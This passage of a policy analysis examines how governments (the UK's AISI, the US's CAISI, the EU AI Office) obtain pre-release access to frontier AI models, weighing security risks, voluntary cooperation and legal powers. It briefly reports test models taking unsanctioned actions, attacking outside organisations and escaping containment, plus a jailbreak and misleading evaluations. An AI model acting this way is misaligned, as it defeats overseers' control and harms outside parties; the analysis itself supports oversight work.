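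- Level 1 is black-box access with basic information. It includes a safeguards-off version and visible reasoning, and they think it would suit a minor update.
- Level 2 adds further training, more control over how the model produces its answers, and details of the company's own evaluations. It would suit a model with significantly greater abilities.
- Level 3 adds full access to the model's internals and to the company's internal test reports. They recommend it for the largest jumps, or when the decision to release depends on the result.

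They thought companies could already offer Level 2. Some had provided parts of it before, such as custom training or the probabilities behind each word the model chose. Those probabilities save testers time, because they can estimate how often a model would give a certain answer without asking it hundreds of times.

Longer evaluations require more support from the developer's staff. They can also make the results less relevant, since the developer may keep changing the model during the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues had only public information, so government testers may have had better access than the reports revealed. Even so, a week is very little time to look for a danger that nobody has seen before.

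In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Unlike testers who receive a finished model, embedded evaluators could in principle watch a model during training, read internal test results and follow up on an incident while people still remember it. They could also investigate whether the company follows its safety policies.

OpenAI has begun to carry out its pledge through the November agreements with four private assessors. Apollo's team will have four months at the company, more than four times the 20 business days in the EU's code. The extra time may not produce more information, because there are limits on what Apollo can see and publish. The assessors are private, so AISI and CAISI get nothing directly from the arrangement, although both could learn from the published reports.

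### The security cost of deeper access

Developers have good reason to be careful about what they hand over, because they can't undo a leak of a model's weights. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

RUSI brought together evaluators, developers and security specialists for three workshops in late 2025, and used their advice to rate how far each type of access adds to each security risk. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, and that an attack would be much harder without it. Medium means that the access helps, and low that it makes a small or indirect difference. These are some of the ratings:

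| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

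RUSI concluded that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest type of access overall, while prompts and evaluation results are among the least risky. But a competitor who sent enough prompts could use the answers to train a copy of the model.

The ratings are informed guesses, and RUSI calls them indicative. Google supported the project and frontier companies took part in the workshops, so companies that control access helped to describe its dangers. RUSI also focused on private evaluators and independent researchers, and excluded access by government regulators. A government institute may be safer in some ways, since it can use classified facilities and staff with security clearances. But it is also an obvious target for foreign spies, especially if it keeps unreleased models from several companies in one place.

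Charnock and colleagues seem to disagree with RUSI about the risk of further training. RUSI puts it in the riskiest category, because someone who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. Charnock and colleagues include it in Level 2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. The risk depends largely on how the developer arranges the training. If testers retrain a separate copy on the developer's computers, and the developer deletes it afterwards, their changes never reach a customer. The testers might still learn things that would help an attacker, so their notes need protecting as well as the model.

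RUSI proposes precautions such as secure computing environments, passwords that expire automatically, and limiting testers to the information they need. It also suggests that developers log and review what evaluators do. This seems reasonable for a private evaluator, but it would conflict with the access without logging that Clifford described. Complete privacy for testers also makes it harder for developers to trust them. Running the model on a government computer would keep the prompts private, but the developer would have to give the government the weights.

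RUSI mainly considered people who steal, leak or misuse something, and largely set aside harm from the model's own behaviour. The July incident was a different kind of security failure. Nobody stole the model. AISI connected a version without cyber filters to the internet and didn't contain it until three days after the test began.

A developer that lends testers a version of its model with the safeguards off now has to consider whether they can control it. On 1 October AISI described security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review is a sensible response to an accident, but it could also give OpenAI more say over how AISI tests its models.

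## How dependable voluntary access has been

All this help is voluntary, so its value depends on how reliable it is. The record covers only three years. At first the main doubt was whether developers would keep their promises, but in 2026 the Trump administration caused more confirmed interruptions than the developers did.

### From Bletchley to regular testing

Early in the Bletchley scheme, Politico reported that the UK institute couldn't get access to some developers' unreleased models. Shortly before the 2024 general election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that any refusal would breach what companies had reportedly agreed at Bletchley. It asked the government to name any companies that had refused and give their reasons, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

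The MPs had only press reports to rely on, and they qualified their criticism with "if true". Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether the institute had tested all the models that companies had promised, and got no response. The promise was also vague, since the committee could refer only to a "reported agreement". A company that refused access in 2024 may have broken its word, or it may have understood the promise differently.

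Access then improved a lot. AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. That September, Anthropic released a model without including AISI in its pre-release evaluations, which ITPro said was the first time the company had done so. If that is right, Anthropic wasn't one of the companies behind the 2024 complaints.

AISI did useful work with this access. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI has several times CAISI's money and staff, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that developers trust AISI more. But it does show how much a foreign body with no power over these companies could achieve through their goodwill.

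These figures don't give a refusal rate, because neither government seems to publish which models it asked to test but couldn't. Thirty tests would suggest dependable access if a government had made 32 requests, but not if it had made 60.

Goodwill may also not fully explain the growth in American access. Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI one day after reports that the administration was considering compulsory reviews before release. The companies must have begun negotiating before those reports, but they probably knew that compulsory review was possible. Anthropic renegotiated its own agreement during a bitter dispute with the government. The Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk in March, after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. That dispute gave Anthropic reasons to help the Commerce Department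 that had nothing to do with trusting the department's testers.

### Washington takes control

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme to give the American government early access to the most capable models. National security agencies write classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access to such a model before any "trusted partner", such as a company that runs critical infrastructure, receives it.

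Austin and Barsky explain in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* that the order explicitly rejects compulsory licences, permits or clearance for AI development. But it gives American agencies access first. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch and the government uses all of its 30 days, everyone else has at most ten days.

The government can also cut off access to models. Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The government cited national security, and it disagreed with Anthropic about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards).

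Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 1 July. According to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), legal commentators said that export controls had never before restricted a live AI service.

Read literally, the order also covered AISI's British staff. It is unclear whether they lost access during those 19 days, though they were running Mythos 5 in their own tests on 25 July. Ordinary customers in allied countries did lose both models, without warning, even though Anthropic had no dispute with them.

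CAISI had little say in the order, although it belongs to the department that issued it. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but the results had little influence on the decision.

### The limits on CAISI's reports

The White House had already begun to limit what CAISI could say in public. In May the Commerce Department removed the announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, less than a week after posting it. The department gave no reason at the time, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal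 report.

Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models and share its results inside government.

The ban can't have been complete, because CAISI and AISI published their joint evaluation of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Publication may have been easier because the model was Chinese. But the reports had still not returned to normal by November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación.

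Developers are not reported to have asked for this. OpenAI talked to the administration about preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for giving the center more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI had its own interests in doing so, since analysts told the Journal that national security officials might slow down releases. But it was about as helpful a partner as a testing body could expect, and its support did not get the reports published.

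### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House finished the voluntary testing framework by the order's deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments that the government invites developers to join.

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, asked for the text of the White House's AI pre-release review framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and later sued. It also wanted to know who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was relying on. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that the government was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The government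 claimed exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn what American agencies worry about. But that doesn't justify hiding how a company joins, how long the government keeps a model, or what happens after a bad result. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson said of unclassified materials that their status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

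The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the NSA makes a technical mistake, no qualified outsider could notice it. The article suggests bringing in government-funded research centres that don't depend on developers' money. It also calls for NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold with the EU's powers to request access, set out in a published law.

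The secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether voluntary access works. Outsiders can't tell which developers take part, whether any have refused, or whether the government has ever used its full 30 days. The framework may be working very well, but it isn't yet evidence for either side.

### September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to vetted American organisations. This excluded AISI, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report. Anthropic described the model as its most advanced for biology and cybersecurity, two of the areas government testers care about most.

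Anthropic declined to explain the decision. Around the launch, it had said it was working with the American government to widen access in the United States and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to leave AISI out, but Minval Politika reports nobody had confirmed this. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

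AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which began the same week. This suggests that the problem was specific to Anthropic, perhaps because of the export controls in June. Alternatively, American agencies may have finished with GPT-6 Astra but still wanted more time with Mythos 5.1.

The problem soon spread to OpenAI. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from Cairncross's office, the Office of the National Cyber Director. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro reported that a senior American official had told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, AISI must have received GPT-6 Astra either after the American review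 or as an exception.

A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard. The timing was awkward because Burnham had spent that week in New York promoting AISI as a leader in global AI safety. His government played down the effect and said AISI still worked closely with OpenAI and Anthropic. That may well have been true, but it doesn't establish whether AISI could test their new models.

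On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the change in a speech the next day. NDTV Profit reported that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, despite his warning about the permanence of any deal that relies on someone else's technology.

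Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two news reports. The request must have come before the first report, so the interruption may have been longer. The 17 days also don't include Mythos 5.1, which AISI had missed more than three weeks before Politico's story. It is also unclear whether American agencies still see each model first.

AISI's work since October suggests that the reversal was real for at least two companies. Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models under test, and AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before it went on sale in November. AISI's report on 1 December covered only OpenAI's models, but the institute plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It is harder to establish whether Anthropic has resumed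 sharing its models before release.

### Who stopped the testers

The failures have different causes, and some are much better established than others.

| Episode | Who was responsible | What testers lost | How certain the cause is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access complaints, 2024 | Unnamed developers | Some British tests before release | Low, since MPs relied on press reports |
| Export restriction, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Possibly AISI's use of two models | High, though the effect on AISI is unclear |
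| Limits on CAISI's reports, from June 2026 | White House officials | Publication of results | Fairly high, though the sources are anonymous |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic, perhaps at Washington's request | A British test before release | Low |
| Request to withhold new models, September 2026 | White House | British tests before release | High, though it is unclear which models AISI missed |

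A close relationship should help most when the developer is free to decide whether to give access. The record up to the summer of 2026 fits this fairly well, since access was patchy when AISI was new and grew as it and the developers worked together. But by then developers had other reasons to cooperate, because their models had become more dangerous and governments were talking more seriously about regulation.

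Mythos 5.1 could have been a good test of the claim, because Anthropic had a published memorandum with the British government, had given AISI private details of its safeguards, and spoke with AISI's staff daily. But the reason for the decision isn't public. If Anthropic made it freely, a very close relationship failed to secure access to one of the most important models of the year. If Washington made it, the episode is little evidence of Anthropic's goodwill or lack of it. Neither side of the argument should therefore rely on it too heavily.

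A developer that wants to give testers access may not feel free to do so if its home government objects. The University of Surrey's researchers therefore recommend that Britain negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The memorandum on joint testing that Britain and the United States signed in 2024 didn't prevent the September request, so a guarantee would have to be much firmer.

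Supporters of close cooperation can point out that the September episode ended with access restored and no new law. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles, which he said had helped ministers talk to technology executives and secure the breakthrough. If he is right, good relations with the companies helped change the American government's mind. The Telegraph gave more credit to Narayan's own lobbying, and a minister has good reason to be polite about the King and the companies, but both explanations could be true.

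A more serious worry is that governments are most likely to intervene when a model looks dangerous. The June restriction covered Anthropic's most capable models, and the September request covered new frontier models from both companies. AISI could therefore get access to nine models out of ten and still miss the one that mattered most.

CAISI had access but could not make much public use of it because of problems with its own government. It had agreements with five developers, and at least one of them lobbied on its behalf. Close ties with a developer may even have hurt it, since Collin Burns lost his job as director partly over his links to Anthropic.

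Under the administration's October plan, the three CAISI officials moving to the White House would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, according to CNA. Cairncross's office had asked developers to keep new models from AISI, and he was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. If the plan goes ahead, the centre may gain influence inside the White House, but its researchers will need Cairncross's support.

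## What legal access powers can and cannot secure

A law could take away a developer's right to refuse access to its models. It would be less effective if the White House asked the developer to refuse, and it might not make the developer's staff any more helpful. The European Union's access powers have been in force since August 2026. Anthropic, two members of the US Congress and a committee of British MPs have each proposed others.

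Such a power could free testers from relying on developers' consent, depending on whether it reaches foreign companies, testers get the model early enough, the help developers are forced to give is good enough, and the state can use what it obtains. The EU's law offers the best evidence, because developers already have to obey it.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, put increasing pressure on a developer in steps, usually starting with questions. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the technical documents that developers have to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. It must give a purpose and a deadline for each request, and warn of the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they say.

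If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. It can also test the model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It must consult a board of member states first. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through the ordinary customer interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

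That phrase was very open to dispute, so the Commission specified in July what it covers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model's weights, the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs of what the testers do, a protection that AISI had to negotiate.

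On paper, this is deeper access than any outside tester of a closed model is known to have had.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Under Article 93, the Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and the detailed rules on access followed eight days later.

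### Models that are not yet on sale

The EU's powers are much weaker before release. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. This became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when models still under test attacked outside organisations.

A Commission official said that the EU wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (Punto Informatico) suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first court battles over the Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already dispute how far the Act reaches.

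Even if the Commission wins that argument, the law would reach an unreleased model only after something had gone wrong. It would not give the AI Office a month with every new model before launch, which is what AISI wants from developers.

The Commission does have one power that could stop a launch. If it finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates. But it would need evidence of the breach, and it isn't clear how it would get any before it has the right to test the model. The developer's documents might contain some, or a body like AISI might already have tested the model with the developer's consent.

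The EU's powers can help testers even without early access. Early access has often mattered less to AISI's cyber tests than having a model's safeguards turned off, and the Commission can demand that for any model on sale in the EU. A law of this type can therefore secure deep access but not early access, while AISI's voluntary arrangements have often provided early access with less depth.

### The first four months

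The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which can't be right because MLex reported them on 26 August.

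The European Commission sent AI companies two sets of questions. In one, it asked leading developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models already on sale. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. A Commission spokesman said the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

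In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's incidents. It considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Several news outlets called the questioning an investigation, but in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, still described investigations as a possible next step.

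On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies a second round of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, how many had happened in Europe, and which models were involved. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, and had answered the earlier questions. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

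American companies that had no need to please the Commission as a partner still answered its questions, presumably because they want to keep selling in Europe. This settles part of the argument about jurisdiction, but it doesn't show what would happen if the Commission asked for something more valuable, such as the weights of Anthropic's best model. The Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to test models yet, and it has announced no fines.

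Four months is too soon to call that a failure. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened cases under that law against X, TikTok and others fairly quickly, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He argues that the platforms nevertheless took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking detailed questions and publishing its preliminary findings.

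### Obeying the law without helping much

The case for goodwill rests largely on the idea that a company can comply with a law and still be very little help. Whoever drafted the EU's regulation seems to have anticipated several of the obvious tactics.

| What an unwilling developer could do | What the Commission can do about it | What testers could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test model on slow or overloaded computers | Set minimum speeds and capacity | Some days at the start |
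| Leave filters or usage limits in place | Demand access without constraints that "materially impede" the test | Time spent arguing over what is material |
| Use the whole deadline and then ask for longer | Refuse an extension that would harm the investigation | Early results |
| Have lawyers answer only the exact question | Fine the company for an incomplete or misleading answer | Problems that nobody thought to ask about |
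| Hand over the model without explaining how to get the best from it | Demand the same access that employees have | What the employees know |

A law deals fairly well with the first three tactics, since a tester can measure a slow connection or notice that a filter is still running. It does much worse when the tester lacks knowledge that the developer's staff have never written down. Suppose an Anthropic engineer has found that a model performs much better at hacking when it keeps its notes in a particular format. Nobody at the AI Office knows to ask about this. Anthropic hasn't lied or withheld any documents, but the test still makes the model look safer than it is.

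The Commission could ask a broader question, such as "What weaknesses do you know about?", and fine any company that left one out. But a company that expects the question every year may stop recording its model's weaknesses. It would still comply, but it would know less about its own model.

A law could have secured some of the help that AISI and CAISI received in 2025, but probably not all of it. A government could order a company to supply several versions of its filters and the scores they assign, but it would struggle to order the kind of quick exchange that CAISI and OpenAI had over ChatGPT Agent, when both sides were still working out what the problem was.

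Virkkunen complained that the overall picture was missing, and her explanation was that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The gap could also be evidence of grudging compliance. But if her explanation is right, neither a fine nor a friendlier relationship would have produced the information, because nobody had it.

It is also hard to know what to ask for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including what kinds of transparency governments should have into private AI development. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that with access alone, developers would still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test, and when to stop testing. She wants a public list of such choices, so that companies would have to disclose what they decided but would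 remain free to make their own decisions. This seems a sensible use of a legal power, since a company can't easily give an uninformative answer to "Why did you stop testing on that date?"

### Two American drafts

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would make the voluntary review under Trump's June order mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before first releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to explain how they trained and tested the model and how they planned to release it, according to MeriTalk.

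The NSA would check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but if the government missed the deadline, the developer could release it.

Thirty days is much longer than many outside testers get. The rule about missed deadlines is also reasonable, because without it an agency could block a model indefinitely by never finishing the review. But under that rule an understaffed reviewer approves models by default, and developers have an incentive to be slow. If a developer hands over the model on the first day and the testers can't log in until the twelfth, the NSA has lost more than a third of its time. Much would depend on whether the thirty-day count pauses until the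 developer has supplied everything, which the Commerce Department might have to settle when it writes the regulations.

The bill would work best against American companies, which can't easily leave. It would do little about a Chinese developer that publishes its weights on a Chinese website. Gottheimer seems to recognise this, since another of his bills would instead use the government's power as a customer, banning Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stopping agencies from buying software that relies on them.

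Neither bill is likely to pass in its current form. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Trump could veto a compulsory review, and Gottheimer's bill has competition from other proposals. Representative Lori Trahan, for example, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors.

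Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it. The framework behind the bill would cover only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models, publish their safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

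Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each developer regularly, and report within 72 hours any imminent danger of the kinds listed in the bill. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

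A developer has obvious reasons to like these terms. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale, and the bill would also override some state laws. The draft comes from a company whose two best models the Commerce Department had forced offline in June without going to a judge. Still, there is a good argument for involving a judge, because the June order showed how much damage a hasty decision can do. The draft is weak as an access law because it sends private evaluators into the companies and leaves government testers to read their reports.

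### Britain's unfinished plans

In January 2025 the British government agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation. It said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It promised to put AISI on a statutory footing.

The promise of a statutory footing was meant only to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers. A statutory footing means that Parliament creates a body by law, which makes it harder for a later minister to abolish it or change its purpose. It doesn't by itself oblige anyone to give that body anything, so AISI could have had its own Act of Parliament and still have needed Anthropic's permission to test Mythos 5.1.

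Ministers then became less eager to legislate. On 8 July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation might eventually play a part, but that AISI was already getting early access to the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI having tested it.

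The Commons committee's report in November was much more ambitious. Its proposed regulator could delay or ban a release, and could also pause dangerous training and testing inside a company and suspend a service already on sale. Developers of high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change to a system would trigger a new assessment, which would help with models that change after testing. The committee wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session, according to SCL.

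AISI would supply the technical evidence while the regulator gave the orders. This arrangement has a practical advantage over the EU's because AISI has already shown it can test frontier models. The AI Office is less prepared. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The committee's plan leaves many details undecided, including how many days testers would get and whether it would cover a model sold only abroad. The four schemes compare roughly as follows.

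| Scheme | Foreign developers | Time before release | Quality of forced help | State's ability to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covers those that sell in the EU | None guaranteed | Very deep access on paper, so far untried | Small safety staff, with outside experts available |
| American AI Security Act | Little hold over models published abroad | 30 days, perhaps 60 | The model and information about its training and tests | Strong on secret threats, but a late review lets the model through |
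| Anthropic's draft bill | Unclear | No fixed period in the published summary | Goes to registered private evaluators | Commerce Department has to convince a judge |
| British committee's plan | Probably those that sell in Britain | Before high-risk releases, length not settled | "Meaningful access", not yet defined | AISI already has experienced testers |

A government that gains access to a model also needs to be able to control it. AISI is probably the most experienced government tester, but eWeek reported that its AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in July. A developer forced to hand over a version without safeguards could reasonably ask what would happen to it.

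### September 2026 with a British access law

The White House's request that developers withhold new models from AISI is a useful test for a hypothetical law. Suppose Parliament had passed an Act in 2025 requiring developers to give AISI every new frontier model 20 business days before selling it in Britain. AISI could ask for a version without safeguards, and a company that refused could not sell the model to British customers.

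The law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because only a British sale triggers the duty and Anthropic offered it only to American organisations.

Parliament could have written a broader law covering every frontier model from any company doing business in Britain. Anthropic would then have had business to lose in Britain, since it sells other models there and is building an assistant for the government's website. But ministers might well have decided not to use the law, because they would have had to threaten services that British people were already using to see a model that none of them could buy.

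The law would have had more effect on the models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September. To sell them in Britain on launch day, the companies would have had to hand them over by about 24 August. If Washington had merely asked them to wait, as it seems to have done, they could have answered that British law required them to hand the models over. AISI would have been in a better position.

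The US government could have responded with an order, as it did in June. That order would have forbidden what British law required, and companies whose staff and computers are mostly in the United States would presumably have obeyed it. Britain could then only have refused to let them sell the models. If the companies had handed the models over on 12 October, after the White House changed its mind, the 20 days would have run until 6 November. British customers would have got the models on 9 November, nearly seven weeks after American customers.

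The delay would have hurt some of those customers, who would have wanted the new models to defend themselves against cyberattacks. Ministers would have been under heavy pressure to waive the test. But the delay would also have cost OpenAI and Anthropic money and given them a strong reason to complain to the White House. An access law would therefore have improved Britain's bargaining position without guaranteeing that AISI saw the models early.

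A legal access power would have been more reliable after a model's release than before it. Once a company sells a model in Britain, it has customers to lose, so AISI could insist on a version with the filters off. The American government could still prevent this by banning the export of such versions, but access would no longer depend on whether the developer was willing to help.

The committee seems to accept that a law has limits here. It asked ministers to publish their aims for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, including international cooperation on access to models, but said that seeking an agreement shouldn't delay safeguards at home.

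### Powers that work without being used

Supporters of access laws often argue that a government rarely has to use them. If a company knows that the state can force it to help, it will volunteer first and try to get better terms.

Developers have a good reason to talk to the Commission voluntarily, since doing so may reduce the formal requests for information they receive. Virkkunen said that certain developers got no questions in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice can also expect more trust and fewer demands for information than non-signatories such as Meta.

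Developers also gave or offered access in the months before the Commission's powers took effect in August. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, and a Commission spokesman said of Anthropic's Mythos that once the powers applied, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. CAISI's three newest agreements came just after talk of compulsory reviews.

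But in each case the companies had other reasons to help. They wanted European customers and good publicity, and they may have thought that the agencies could do something useful with the models. Britain's AISI had no power to compel companies, but it published findings on Mythos within days of the model's announcement. The EU, which was about to gain some of the strongest such powers in the world, was still asking for access. This suggests that technical skill and an established relationship brought access sooner than the prospect of a fine did.

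Both explanations may be partly right, since developers can respect AISI and still hope to prevent a British law. But the second motive could weaken if companies conclude that no law is coming. The committee's report may have helped AISI simply by making a law seem possible.

### What enforcement might do to trust

The strongest objection to giving AISI itself such powers is the Tony Blair Institute's argument that companies are candid with a technical body because it can't punish them. The EU's experience should eventually show whether this is right, since the AI Office both examines developers and can help to fine them. There is little evidence so far. The companies have kept reporting incidents, but the law requires them to, and only they know whether they have stopped sharing other information.

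Bank supervision suggests that the objection is too pessimistic. The largest American banks have long had government examiners who work in their offices all year, can see almost any record they ask for, and talk to staff constantly. The examiners usually deal with problems by writing privately to the bank and asking it to fix them. A bank has strong reasons to stay on good terms with its examiners, and few people think the relationship would improve if the bank could send them away.

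The law also makes it safer for banks to be frank. An American bank can show its federal supervisor a confidential legal document without losing the right to withhold it from people who are suing the bank. An AI access law could copy this protection quite easily, which would address one of the main reasons for a company's lawyers to keep engineers away from government testers.

One drawback of bank-style supervision is that examiners keep most of their findings secret, whereas much of AISI's value to the public comes from what it publishes. Legal powers and daily contact also don't guarantee that a supervisor will act. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its examiners had spotted many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them fast enough.

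Bank supervisors also have licensing power, which no AI testing body has. A bank needs a licence to take deposits, even through a branch in a foreign country, so it has to settle access before it starts trading. An AI developer needs no licence to train a model or to sell it in Britain or the United States. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, according to Martino Lena. These teams would work like resident bank examiners, but with no licence to withdraw, they would have to rely on fines and orders after the fact if a company stopped cooperating.

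## Whether governments can supply their own compute and staff

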